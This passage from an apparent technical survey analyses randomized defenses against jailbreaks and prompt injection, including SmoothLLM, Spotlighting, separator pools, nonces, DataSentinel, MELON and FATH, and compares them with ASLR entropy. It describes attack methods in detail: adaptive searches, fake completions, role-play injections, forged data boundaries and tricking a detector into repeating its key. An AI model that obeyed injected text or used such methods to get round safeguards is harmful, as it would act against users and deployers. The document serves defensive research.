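| Defense | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four deterministic defenses | 0% | 0–2% | 0% |
| Random token replacement | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Random masking | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM | 62% | 68% | 64% |

The randomized defenses did much better, but the attack still beat SmoothLLM on 38% of requests for Vicuna and 32% for Llama 2. Robey and colleagues had reported less than 1% for both models with swaps and enough copies. Some of that increase may not be real, because the judges in both papers check only for refusal phrases. Robey and colleagues describe heavily altered prompts to which the model replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and their judge counted that reply as a successful attack.

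Chen and colleagues think that randomness obstructed the search and that the attack missed many successful inputs, so they don't take the high refusal rates as evidence of safety. They support this with an argument about safety detectors. An attacker who may add 20 tokens can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, for instance by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. A detector should then change its verdict, so its true robustness to suffixes of that length must be low.

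That argument is convincing for a detector on its own, but less so for a complete system. A model that received such a prompt would presumably refuse, and the table counts refusals as successes for the defense. It therefore doesn't show that a successful jailbreak exists for the requests the systems still refused. The refusal rates are best read as upper limits on robustness, and it is unclear how far below them the true values lie.

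### Hard to attack, impossible to attack, and secret

Papers on randomized defenses can easily run three claims together:

- **The defense is hard to optimize against.** This concerns a particular search with a particular budget. For the resizing defense, a better search took the accuracy from 32.8% to 0% although nothing about the defense had changed.
- **No successful input exists.** More exactly, no input that the attacker may use succeeds on most draws. One example is enough to refute this, but a failed search can't prove it. A certificate can, within its radius.
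- **The draw is secret.** This can be true of a defense that fails against every attacker who knows the distribution.

The results for SmoothLLM and the other randomized text defenses mainly support the first claim. That has some practical value. Robey and colleagues count about 256,000 queries for GCG to produce one suffix, and averaging each score over ten draws would raise this to 2.56 million. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner object to treating such extra work as robustness, arguing that a defense doesn't become more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. The objection seems strongest when attackers can search on their own copy of a model and share the result, because only one of them has to run the search. It is weaker when every query goes through a company that charges for it and may notice the attack.

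### Jailbreaks that need no search

Jailbreaks written in ordinary language may survive most draws without any optimization. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested this on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. They used 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, many of them long role-playing scenarios. The prompts have no fragile suffix, because the attack is in the meaning of the whole text. Pratap and colleagues therefore predicted that α, the chance that one altered copy breaks the attack, would be close to zero, and that the vote would match the undefended model's behavior.

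The results fit that prediction. With ten copies and 10% of characters swapped, the attacks succeeded in 91 of 600 attempts (15.17%), compared with 80 (13.33%) without the defense, a difference that could easily be chance. Only two of the six models could have shown a benefit, because the other four refused all 100 prompts even without the defense. IBM's Granite 4.1 complied with 56 prompts undefended and 49 defended, which is not a statistically significant improvement. Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with more prompts when defended, 38 instead of 24. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the typos disturb the surface features that the model learned to refuse while leaving the request intelligible. The increase is significant taken alone (p ≈ 0.03), but it is the largest of 30 comparisons, and they did not correct for that.

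These attackers didn't know about the defense, so they didn't adapt to it. An informed attacker could choose the prompts that typos weaken least, so the audit is a fairly lenient test of the second premise. It also doesn't cover every fluent attack. SmoothLLM did weaken PAIR, perhaps because prompts that a program has adjusted to one model depend more on their exact wording than a long role-play does.

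Paraphrasing prompts worked no better as a defense than adding typos. In the same audit, the attacks succeeded 16% of the time against the rewriting defense SemanticSmooth, and both of the vulnerable models complied more often with the defense than without it. Pratap and colleagues attribute this to the defense's aim of preserving a prompt's meaning. Every faithful rewrite of a role-playing jailbreak still contains the jailbreak, so choosing a rewrite at random doesn't remove it.

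## Defenses that rely on a secret marker

Some defenses use a random draw much like a password, leaving the attacker's text readable instead of damaging it as perturbation defenses do. The defender puts a marker around untrusted text, or attaches one to trusted data, and tells the model what the marker means. An attacker who knows the marker can forge it to make part of the untrusted text seem to come from a trusted source. If the marker is random, the attacker has to guess it.

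These defenses mainly target prompt injection. They depend on a randomly drawn marker that is hard to guess and does not leak. Even if the marker stays secret, an injection that works without any marker will work whichever one is drawn.

### From fixed markers to random ones

Researchers at Microsoft proposed an early family of such defenses, called Spotlighting. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the untrusted text. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words. Encoding converts the text to a format such as base64, which a capable model can still read. In each version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

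The tests of delimiting, datamarking and encoding used 1,000 documents containing a simple injected instruction to reply with one keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents, delimiting roughly halved the attack success rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to 0%. The markers didn't need to be secret, because the attacks didn't try to imitate them.

Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting, since an attacker who has read the system prompt can add the same delimiters. They tell developers to assume that the whole system prompt has leaked, and suggest choosing a new random marking symbol for each call to the model, so that a leaked symbol would be out of date.

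They also admit that they don't know why Spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) partly explains a version that inserts a marking token into emails every eight characters. That version worked more like SmoothLLM's typos than like a password. It worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instructions, which made the model less likely to respond to them.

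Polymorphic Prompt Assembling relies much more on the random choice. For each request, the defense does the following:

1. It picks a separator, meaning a pair of opening and closing strings, at random from a fixed list.
2. It places the user's input between the two strings.
3. It picks a system prompt template and fills in the separator, so that the model knows where the input begins and ends.

This takes about 0.06 milliseconds and no extra calls to a model.

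To build the list, the designers tested 100 separators against variants of their 20 strongest attacks and kept 20 that the attacks broke less than 20% of the time. A language model then wrote variations on the best ones over several rounds. This produced 84 separators, each of which the attacks broke at most 10% of the time, with an average of at most 5%. Long runs of ordinary keyboard symbols with labels such as "BEGIN" did best, while separators made of emoji never got below 10%. All these rates assume that the attacker has not guessed the separator, so the differences must come from how clearly each separator marks a boundary for the model.

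The main test used 1,200 attack texts of 12 kinds, taken or adapted from earlier research and each tried five times per model. Llama 3 was the most vulnerable model, with a success rate of 8.17%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 with 4.28%. The rate was below 2% for both GPT-4 (1.92%) and GPT-3.5 (1.83%). *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* calculates the risk from an attacker who knows the list of separators but not the current one. It reports no test of such an attack, and it doesn't compare choosing separators at random with using one good separator for every request, so it is hard to tell how much the randomness adds.

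A marker can be secret and still do very little if the system prompt explains it badly. With the same list of separators, attack success rates against GPT-3.5 ranged from 21% to 95% across five system prompts. The main test used the best of these five prompt styles, so this smaller test presumably used harder attacks.

### Giving the attacker the marker

The most direct way to measure the value of secrecy is to give the attacker the secret and see what changes. Choi, Kim and colleagues did this in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026). They studied injections that pose as trusted data instead of as instructions. For example, part of an email might look like a separate email from a colleague, or a comment on a software project might appear to come from its maintainer.

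A product review on a shopping site can imitate the entry for a harmless button but carry the identifier of the "Buy Now" button. Choi and colleagues used this attack successfully on three web agents, Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser, which all numbered page elements in order. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gave each element a random identifier.

They then tested random markers on six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each marker was a six-character nonce, a random value meant to be used once. The test covered two kinds of data:

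- **JSON** is a text format that stores data as named fields. The defense added the nonce to the end of each field name, and an extra instruction told the model to trust only fields with the correct suffix.
- **Web pages** reached the model as a list of elements such as buttons and links. Here the nonce replaced the number that identifies each element.

The table gives the range of attack success rates across the six models.

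| | JSON | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 31.3–43.3% | 33.3–100% |
| Nonces, attacker uses none | 0–3.0% | 0% |
| Nonces, attacker guesses wrong | 0–1.5% | 0% |
| Nonces, attacker guesses right | 0–3.0% | 60–100% |

The samples were small. The percentages are consistent with 67 attacks per model on JSON, where 3.0% would be two successes, and perhaps as few as 15 per model on web pages. The difference between JSON and web pages is still far too large to be due to chance.

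On web pages, the defense protected models because the nonce was secret. An attacker with the right nonce succeeded at least as often as one facing no defense, and more often on four of the six models. Against Claude Opus 4.5, for example, the success rate was 33% with ordinary numbers and 73% with a correctly guessed nonce. A random-looking identifier may make a forged entry more convincing, but with so few attacks that is only a guess.

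On JSON data, knowing the correct nonce barely helped the attacker. Choi and colleagues take this to confirm that randomization is effective for such data. The defended system did resist the attacks, but the nonce's secrecy can't explain why it resisted attackers who knew the nonce.

### What else could explain the JSON result

Choi and colleagues did not test other explanations separately, so the following is inference from their experimental setup. Three differences between the JSON and web tests seem relevant.

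One difference is that the JSON test included an extra instruction that explicitly told the model which fields to trust, which may have made it more suspicious of anything odd in the data. The web test only replaced numbers with nonces.

Another is that the JSON forgeries were inexact. Software that stores text in a JSON field normally puts a backslash before each quotation mark so that a program doesn't mistake it for the end of the field. The attacker's fake fields therefore contained backslashes that real ones didn't, even when the suffix was correct. Without the defense, models often treated the fake fields as real despite this difference. Having to check the end of every field name may make a model more likely to detect the backslashes. Web agents don't escape the characters that set off page elements, so a forged button with the right identifier could look identical to a real one.

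The nonces also served different purposes. In a real web agent, the nonce identifies the element. The agent looks it up in an internal table to find what to click, so a wrong identifier can't lead to the "Buy Now" button even if the review has completely fooled the model. The test had no such table and scored only the models' answers. But its attacks targeted a particular element's identifier, so a forged entry with the wrong identifier may have failed simply because it named something else. In JSON, the nonce is only a label on the field name. The attacker wants the model to report a false value, such as a forged sender, and the defense depends entirely on whether the model takes the label into account.

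One could separate these explanations by running the JSON test with the same instruction but a fixed, public suffix. If the attacks still failed, the randomness would be unnecessary, at least against attacks of this kind.

Random markers were also less effective in complete agents. Choi and colleagues ran 108 attacks on an agent built on GPT-5.2, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as handling email and bank transfers. Adding nonces to field names lowered the attack success rate from 49.1% to 28.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only slightly, from 86.5% to 83.3%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For example, when asked to total all transactions, the agent included a fake one even though its field names had the wrong nonce.

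### Why a model is not a parser

A parser is the part of a program that splits text into its components by fixed rules. Attacks on parsers, such as SQL injection against databases, succeed only if the attacker's text contains the exact characters that the parser treats as a boundary. If the boundary is a long random string, the parser treats everything else as data, including a guess that is wrong by one character, so the comparison to a password works well for a parser.

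A language model has no such rule. It reads the marker, the instructions about the marker and the attacker's text as one stream of tokens, and estimates what should come next. Hines and colleagues compare this to early telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as the callers' voices. The control signals used separate frequencies to prevent accidental interference, but people who could produce the right tones could still make free long-distance calls. Telephone companies solved the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel, but Hines and colleagues see no straightforward way to do that with common language models. They think the problem is worse in language models, because instructions and data don't even have the equivalent of separate frequencies.

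Choi and colleagues tested how closely a forged boundary must match the real one for an attack to work. On undefended GPT-5.2, they replaced the escaped JSON characters with others that a parser would reject, some similar-looking and some unrelated. These attacks succeeded 36% to 43% of the time, compared with 42% for the escaped characters. On web pages, exact boundaries worked every time and inexact ones 20% to 53% of the time. On JSON, the overall structure mattered more than the exact characters. Across the six models, complete fake records succeeded 31% to 43% of the time, compared with 12% to 20% for loose fake fields.

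The usual remedy for a parser, removing or escaping the dangerous characters, therefore interferes with ordinary use of a language model. A filter has to strip everything that a model might take for a boundary, including characters that web addresses and file paths need. Such a filter reduced the attack success rate on JSON to at most 3%, but it also lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary questions from 81–85% to 68–72%.

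An attacker can also suggest a boundary with words alone. In fake completion, one of the 12 kinds of attack on Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, the attacker pretends that the model has already finished its task. This was the most successful kind on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with success rates of 4.8% and 5.8%. Those rates are low, but a larger pool of separators would probably not lower them much, because the attack doesn't need a separator.

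### Injections without a forged boundary

Many injections don't imitate a boundary. On Llama 3, the two most successful attacks on Polymorphic Prompt Assembling were role-playing (33.4% success rate) and telling the model to disregard earlier directions (25.2%). Attacks that used special characters to disrupt how the model parses the prompt succeeded only 0.4% of the time. An attacker can put any of these inside the separators, and the model can follow the injected instructions even when it correctly identifies where the untrusted text begins and ends.

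Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in Spotlighting, using much stronger attacks. They had a language model propose injections, scored each one against the defended system and used the results to write better ones, with up to 800 queries per task. They report that this search succeeded over 95% of the time on the AgentDojo benchmark, where the ready-made attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

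Spotlighting added little protection on most of these models. The search succeeded 99% of the time against the defense on each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection. Without the defense, the rates were 100%, 100% and 96%. Spotlighting didn't slow the search much either. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 14 with the defense and 13 without. GPT-5 Mini was an exception, with a success rate of 47% with the defense and 75% without, though Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would raise its rate too.

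The search needs feedback after every try, but an attacker who can build a private copy of the system can get feedback from that copy. The median of 14 queries is also not much of an obstacle.

Nasr and colleagues describe Spotlighting as marking text with special delimiters, the version that Hines and colleagues advise against, so their results may not carry over fully to datamarking or encoding. Still, random delimiters would probably not have helped. The successful injections that Nasr and colleagues print present the attacker's task as a routine step toward the user's own, such as a check to complete before the model can answer, and they do not forge delimiters. A model that follows such text is acting on a claim in the data about what the user's task requires, not misreading where the data ends.

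Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting. They ran only one scenario both with and without Spotlighting, and a larger share of attempts succeeded with it than without it on four of the six models. Entrants varied widely in skill and effort, so this is weak evidence that Spotlighting does harm, but the results show no consistent benefit.

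### Secrets inside a detector

Other defenses use a secret to detect an injection before it does damage. DataSentinel tells a separate detection model to repeat a short random key and ignore the suspicious text that follows. If the key is missing from the answer, DataSentinel treats this as a sign that the model followed an instruction in the text, and flags the text as contaminated.

In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) train the detection model to be easier to distract, so that it more often fails to repeat the key when the text contains an injection. They assume that the attacker knows everything, including the detection model's weights, except the key, and compare this to the standard assumption about secret keys in cryptography. With a seven-character key, the detector missed at most 7% of existing attacks and raised almost no false alarms.

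They also tested an adaptive attack that averaged over the randomness. It used random substitute keys in place of the real one to search for text that would make the detection model repeat whatever key it received. In most cases, the detector still missed no more than 6% of adaptive attacks. It missed 87% when the user's task and the attacker's task were both to judge whether a text was positive or negative, since such an attack can work without giving the model a new instruction. The search was fairly weak. It ran for 50 steps and used one substitute key per step, so each score depended heavily on a single random key.

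The comparison with cryptography has a deeper problem. In a cryptographic system, the attacker's message can't use a key that the attacker doesn't have, but DataSentinel puts the key and the attacker's text in the same prompt, and the model reading them will repeat the key if the text leads it to. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan et al., 2025) describes an attack that exploits this weakness without optimization or access to the model's weights. The injected text got the detection model to pass its test and then misled the main model. Detection rates fell as low as 1.5%, and the attacker's task succeeded up to 88% of the time. The detection model's special training made it more vulnerable, because a model that readily follows injected text is also easier to steer into repeating the key.

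Liu and colleagues had tried handwritten attacks with the same aim and detected nearly all of them. Here again, the failure of one adaptive attack was poor evidence that the next would fail.

Nasr and colleagues also defeated DataSentinel, with an attacking model that they trained by reinforcement learning. The attacking model had to make the main model detect spam when the user had asked it to judge whether a text's tone was positive or negative, or the reverse. The attack got past the detector in every case, and the main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. During training, the attacking model's score included how likely the detection model was to produce the key, which a real attacker could not measure for an unknown key. However, under Liu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker could measure that likelihood for substitute keys on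 a private copy of the detection model. The attack text that Nasr and colleagues print only redefines the task and doesn't contain the key.

*MELON* (2025) presents a defense with a different kind of secret. The defense runs an agent twice on the same retrieved data, once with the user's request and once with a neutral prompt that normally requires no tools (actions such as sending an email). If the agent tries to use a tool in the same way in both runs, the request probably came from the data, so the defense reports an attack. The attacker isn't supposed to know the neutral prompt or that there is a second run. Neither is a random draw, and both are part of the published design, so they don't count as secrets under Kerckhoffs' principle.

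The search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 without any information about the defense. With full information, it succeeded 95% of the time, because it found injections that took effect only in the run with the user's request. The rates on the other three models were 71% to 89%. Hiding the design therefore helped somewhat, but attackers can learn it from the published paper.

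Choosing the neutral prompt at random probably wouldn't help much, because an injection that responds only to the expected user request doesn't need to detect the neutral prompt.

MELON made attacks harder for people who didn't know about it. In the one competition scenario that tested it, the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning fell from 11.1% of attempts to 0.4%, and the rate also fell on four of the other five models. Participants still found 69 successful attacks.

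### Letting ordinary code check the marker

In a real web agent, ordinary code looks up the identifier that the model chooses, so only an exact match leads to the element. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *FATH*, apply a similar check to the model's answer. They argue that putting random tags around untrusted text is not enough, because an injection can contradict the rule about the tags. Their defense lets the model respond to every instruction it finds, but requires it to put its response to the user between one pair of secret tags and everything else between another. A simple program then extracts the text between the correct tags and discards the rest. The tags change with each query and are computed from a key with a hash-based message authentication code, a standard cryptographic function.

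The program accepts only an exact match, so it rejects approximate forgeries that a model might accept. Wang and colleagues report attack success rates near 0% on GPT-3.5, including when attackers knew the design but not the tags. On Llama 3, they report a 0% success rate for attacks optimized with full access to the model.

The tags prove only that the model put an answer in the right place. The model must be given the tags to use them, just as DataSentinel's detection model must be given its key, and nothing in the program prevents it from putting the answer to an injected instruction between the user's tags. Wang and colleagues' attacks rarely caused this mistake. A search like Nasr and colleagues', with a score that rewards it, would be a harder test.

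## How many bits a secret needs

When ordinary code checks a marker, as in FATH, a forgery works only if it matches exactly. Much the same is true when an attacker has to guess a randomized memory address. The protection depends on how likely the attacker's best guess is to be right, and the most familiar measure of randomness can be a very misleading guide to that probability.

### Shannon entropy and min-entropy

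Let p(r) be the probability that the defender draws the value r. The Shannon entropy of the draw is

H = − sum over r of p(r) log₂ p(r).

Its unit is the bit, and it is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the value. Min-entropy depends only on the likeliest value:

H_min = − log₂(max over r of p(r)).

If a secret has min-entropy H_min, the attacker's best single guess is right with probability 2^(−H_min), and k different guesses at the same draw succeed with probability at most k times that. If all n possible values are equally likely, Shannon entropy and min-entropy both equal log₂ n. Otherwise, min-entropy is less than log₂ n.

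Shannon entropy can be much higher than min-entropy, which makes a secret look harder to guess than it is. Suppose a program should put a random 128-bit marker around each document, but a bug makes it use a fixed default half the time. The default contributes 0.5 bits to the Shannon entropy. Each of the 2^128 random values has probability 2^(−129), and together they contribute 0.5 × 129 = 64.5 bits, for a total of 65 bits. The min-entropy is only 1 bit, because an attacker who always guesses the default is right half the time.

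A milder bias also makes a secret easier to guess. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories give the example of 128 flips of a coin that lands heads three times out of four. The min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the most likely result (here, all heads), is 53.1 bits, while the Shannon entropy is about 104 bits. NIST uses min-entropy to measure unpredictability in its SP 800-90 series on generating random bits.

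### Guessing a memory address

Address-space layout randomization (ASLR) is the best-studied defense that relies on a secret of limited size. A running program keeps its code, shared libraries and data in separate regions of memory. Some bugs let an attacker overwrite the values that determine what the program does next. In a buffer overflow, for example, input that is too long for its reserved space overwrites neighboring memory. To take control, the attacker usually must supply the address of something useful, such as a library function. Without randomization, that address may be the same on every machine that runs the program.

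ASLR adds a random offset to the starting address of each region. Everything in a region normally moves together, so one offset determines many addresses. Only some bits of an address can be random, partly because operating systems allocate memory in fixed-size pages. A wrong guess normally crashes the program.

In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004), Shacham, Page and colleagues tested how long guessing would take. Their target was the Apache web server on a 32-bit Linux machine with PaX, a security extension that provided ASLR. The latest version of Apache at the time had no known buffer overflow, so they added one modeled on a real bug in an Oracle module.

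PaX randomized three areas of memory, with 16, 16 and 24 bits. The attack needed only one of the 16-bit offsets, which had 65,536 possible values, so finding it should take 32,768 guesses on average. Each wrong guess crashed one of Apache's worker processes, but the server replaced it with another that had the same offsets, so the search could continue. Over ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds to compromise the server, with an average of 216 seconds.

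Shacham and colleagues estimated that at most 20 bits could be random on such a machine without major changes to how it managed memory. That would make the attack 16 times slower, so it would take about an hour on average. They expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 random bits, and ruled out guessing that many over a network because someone would notice the attack. At the speed of their experiment, guessing 40 bits would take more than a century on average.

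### Why nominal bits overstate protection

In the Apache attack, 56 random bits in total gave only 16 bits of protection. To account for this kind of gap, Herlands, Hobson and Donovan (2014) proposed a measure called effective entropy in *Effective Entropy for Memory Randomization Defenses*. It is the uncertainty that remains for a particular kind of attacker once we take the connections between memory regions into account, so it depends on the threat model as well as the defense.

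They applied it to 32-bit Linux, where a common form of ASLR gave most regions between 8 and 19 bits of entropy but left the program's own code at a fixed address. That code contains jumps and refers to pointers that lead into other regions. An attacker with modern methods could use them to reach a library function without knowing where the library was, so the effective entropy against such an attacker was zero.

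Randomizing the program's code as well raised the effective entropy, but Herlands and colleagues warned that protecting only some regions may not stop an attack, because the attacker can use the others. They concluded that the minimum entropy, meaning the entropy of the weakest region, often matters more than the mean or maximum. This is different from min-entropy. A system can have high min-entropy in every region but one and may still be open to attack through that region.

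Current 64-bit systems also have fewer random bits than their address size suggests. *The Illusion of Randomness* (2024) measured the positions of memory objects in millions of samples from Linux, Windows 11 and macOS. On an Intel machine, in theory, at most 35 bits of an address can be random. One bit separates programs from the kernel (the core of the operating system), and page alignment and hardware limits rule out others. The table shows the estimated Shannon entropy for the two kinds of object that attackers most often need.

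| System | Program code | Shared libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Linux 5.17 | 28.9 bits | 28.8 bits |
| Linux 6.4 | 28.8 bits | 28.9 bits if small, 19.0 if large |
| Windows 11 | 17.0 bits | 19.0 bits |
| macOS on an M1 chip | 11.6 bits | 15.6 bits |

The drop for large Linux libraries came from a performance improvement in version 5.18. It aligns libraries larger than 2 megabytes to 2-megabyte boundaries, which removes about nine bits of randomness from their addresses. One of these libraries is the standard C library, which attackers often target because it contains so many useful functions.

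Some of the lost bits come from uneven distributions. On Windows, heap addresses (the heap holds data that a program creates as it runs) follow a triangular distribution, probably because the system adds two independent random numbers. As with the total of two dice, middle values are the most likely. If the two numbers have equal ranges, the min-entropy is only about 0.7 bits below the Shannon entropy. Some macOS allocations are much worse, with as little as 3.2 bits of Shannon entropy, and their min-entropy can't be higher than that.

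*The Illusion of Randomness* assumes an attacker who can make 300 attempts per second. At that rate, trying every value would take about an hour for a 20-bit secret and about 41 days for a 30-bit secret. In 500 test runs against a Linux program that used the large C library, guessing took 33 minutes on average. With eight attacks in parallel, the first success came after about four minutes.

These estimates also assume that only one address will work. If an attacker can fill a large area of memory with copies of the same data, any address that lands on a copy may work. In one Linux case, this reduced the secret from about 24.5 bits to an effective 12 bits, or a 1 in 4,096 chance per guess. Guessing it at the same speed would take about 14 seconds. The strength of a secret therefore depends on the total probability of all the draws on which a guess works.

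Google Project Zero's *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (2025) describes a case on Android phones where the randomness is missing altogether. Linux can place its kernel at a random address, but the kernel also has a second set of addresses for all physical memory, called the linear map. On 64-bit Arm systems, Linux no longer randomizes this map. Pixel phones also load the kernel at the same physical location every time they start. An attacker can therefore calculate a working address for kernel data even when the kernel's main address is random.

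These addresses don't let an attacker run kernel code directly, but reading and changing kernel data is often enough. The Linux developers had stopped randomizing the map to leave room for memory added while the system is running. When Project Zero reported the two problems, the Linux and Pixel teams considered both intended behavior.

*Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization* (Wollman and Hastings, 2026) describes a more basic omission in OSv, which packages one application and a small operating system into a single program. OSv chose most addresses deterministically, so different instances had nearly identical memory layouts. Wollman and Hastings added random placement for the application and for the memory areas called thread stacks.

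### Counting the bits in a prompt marker

The same calculation applies to the markers in prompts. If the defender chooses a marker uniformly at random, its min-entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible markers.

| Secret | Min-entropy | Chance that one guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| One of 84 separators | 6.4 bits | 1 in 84 |
| Offset in the Apache attack | 16 bits | 1 in 65,536 |
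| Six characters, each one of 36 | 31.0 bits | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| 24 hexadecimal characters | at most 96 bits | at best 1 in 8 × 10^28 |

The pool of 84 is from Polymorphic Prompt Assembling. It has fewer possible values than any of the memory secrets in the earlier table, although an attacker may not be able to test guesses against a language model hundreds of times per second. The six-character figure applies to the nonces of Choi and colleagues if each character is equally likely to be any of 26 letters or ten digits. Their example identifier from ChatGPT Atlas has eight hexadecimal characters, which could hold up to 32 bits.

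*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) has the longest marker. It replaces the fixed pool with a new pair of separators for each request, made by hashing the time, a session identifier and 16 random bytes. Each separator includes 24 hexadecimal characters (96 bits) of the hash. Hashing can't add entropy, so 96 bits is only an upper limit on the entropy of those characters, and anyone who obtains or guesses the inputs can compute the separator.

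Effective entropy counts only the bits an attacker must guess. The opening and closing separators contain 192 bits in total, but an attacker who needs to forge just the closing one has to guess at most 96. Polymorphic Prompt Assembling can also choose the wording of its system prompt at random. Five equally likely wordings and 84 separators would give 420 combinations, or 8.7 bits, but if a forged separator works with any of the wordings, the attacker has only 6.4 bits to guess.

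### The breach formula

*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* gives a formula for the risk from an attacker who has the list of separators. Suppose the list has n separators, the defender picks one uniformly, and the attacker guesses one at random.

1. The guess is right with probability 1/n. The formula assumes that the attack then always succeeds.
2. The guess is wrong with probability (n − 1)/n. The attack may still succeed without matching the separator. Let b be the average probability of this over all the separators, called the mean breach rate.

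Adding the two cases gives

P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) · b.

With 100 separators and a mean breach rate of 5%, the risk is 1% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.95%. We can also write the formula as

P = b + (1 − b)/n.

The second term is the extra risk from guessing, and it shrinks toward zero as the list grows. The first term doesn't depend on n, so the total risk can't fall below it.

| Number of separators | Risk if b = 5% | Risk if b = 1% |
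|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.75% | 5.95% |
| 84 | 6.13% | 2.18% |
| 100 | 5.95% | 1.99% |
| 1,000 | 5.10% | 1.10% |
| 2.2 billion | 5.00% | 1.00% |

The designers also work out a case with 1,000 separators and a breach rate of 1%, which gives a risk of 1.099%. Most of the improvement comes from the better separators, because at a breach rate of 5%, increasing the list from 100 to 1,000 lowers the risk only from 5.95% to 5.10%. At that rate, a list of just 19 separators reduces the extra risk from guessing to 5 percentage points, which equals the floor that remains however long the list is.

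The attacks in the designers' main test did not try to guess the current separator, so their success rates, such as 1.83% on GPT-3.5 and 8.17% on Llama 3, can serve as estimates of b. With 84 separators, the formula gives an attacker who also guesses a success rate of about 3.0% on GPT-3.5 and 9.3% on Llama 3. Both figures are averages over all the kinds of attack tested, but a real attacker can pick the most effective one. Even an unlimited number of separators would not lower the 33.4% success rate of role-playing attacks on Llama 3.

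### Why longer markers soon stop helping

Experiments by Dorzhiev and Liu show how often attacks can succeed even when the attacker can't guess the secret. One of their attacks, which combined altered spellings with urgent language, succeeded against Llama 3.3 in 88 of 100 attempts with the fixed pool and in 38 of 100 with the new 96-bit separators. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the numbers were 45 and 38, a difference that could be due to chance. An attacker has almost no chance of guessing a properly random 96-bit separator, so the remaining successes must have another cause.

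Dorzhiev and Liu present the improvement on Llama as a benefit of generating separators dynamically, but harder guessing can't explain much of it. A single guess from a pool of 84 is right only 1.2% of the time, so making the separator impossible to guess should lower the success rate by at most 1.2 percentage points, and the measured drop was 50 points. The new separators also differ in format, since they all have the word "BEGIN" or "END" and a long string of characters between rows of equals signs. The original designers had found that long separators with explicit labels work best, so the format may have caused much of the improvement. The experiment didn't include a fixed separator in the same format, which would be a useful comparison.

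The floor is the main difference from ASLR. To compare the two, let s be the success rate after a right guess and w the rate after a wrong one:

P = s/n + (1 − 1/n) · w.

With ASLR, w is normally close to zero because a wrong address crashes the program. Each additional bit of effective entropy then halves the attacker's chance of success per attempt, so a system designer can reduce the risk by adding bits. *LIPPEN (2026)*, a proposal for encrypting pointers, describes conventional ASLR as only probabilistic protection and lists its entropy as 19 to 28 bits.

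The results of Choi and colleagues fit both patterns. On web pages, attacks succeeded only when the guessed nonce was right, so a longer nonce should help about as much as it does in ASLR, although the samples were too small to rule out a true w of a few percent. On JSON data, attacks rarely succeeded even with the right nonce, so a longer one could reduce their success very little.

A failed guess is also harder to notice in a prompt. Anyone monitoring a system would easily spot thousands of crashing processes, but a model that ignores an injection may give a normal answer.

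A designer therefore needs to know w before choosing a marker's length. If w is 5%, a uniform 10-bit marker adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a single attempt, so lengthening it to 96 bits can't reduce the risk by more than that. Extra bits help much more if only an exact match can succeed. An attacker who makes a million guesses has at most about a 0.05% chance of finding a uniform six-character nonce, unless the system reveals it some other way.

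## How a secret leaks out

Min-entropy measures how hard a draw is to guess for an attacker who has seen none of it, but attackers usually see something. A crash, a delay or a careless answer can reveal some or all of the draw, and extra bits then help little. Operating systems had this problem long before language models did.

### From one address to a whole region

ASLR moves each region of memory as a block, so distances within a region don't change. Suppose an attacker knows from a copy of a software library that one function starts 4,096 bytes after another. If a bug makes the running program reveal the earlier function's address, the attacker can add 4,096 to get the later one's, and can locate everything else in the library the same way. Security researchers call this kind of leak memory disclosure. A single disclosed pointer (a stored address) can reduce a library's effective entropy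 from 28 bits to zero.

Such bugs are so common that Oikonomopoulos, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2016), in *Poking Holes in Information Hiding*, no longer count ASLR as a strong defense on its own. Newer defenses instead use ASLR for information hiding. They put the most sensitive data in a region at a random address and remove every pointer to that region from the rest of memory. An attacker who can read any address then has no pointer to follow to the region, and reading at random usually hits unused memory, which crashes the program.

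Oikonomopoulos and colleagues located hidden memory regions without reading them. A hidden region divides the unused memory around it into gaps whose sizes depend on where the region lies. The researchers inferred those sizes from whether a program could reserve large amounts of memory. The method worked on several real servers with few or no crashes.

Each attempt gives the attacker the answer to one yes-or-no question. The best questions halve the remaining possibilities, so 28 of them are enough to pick out one value among 2^28. Guessing the complete value is a poor question because the answer is nearly always no, which rules out only one possibility.

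### Learning a secret in parts

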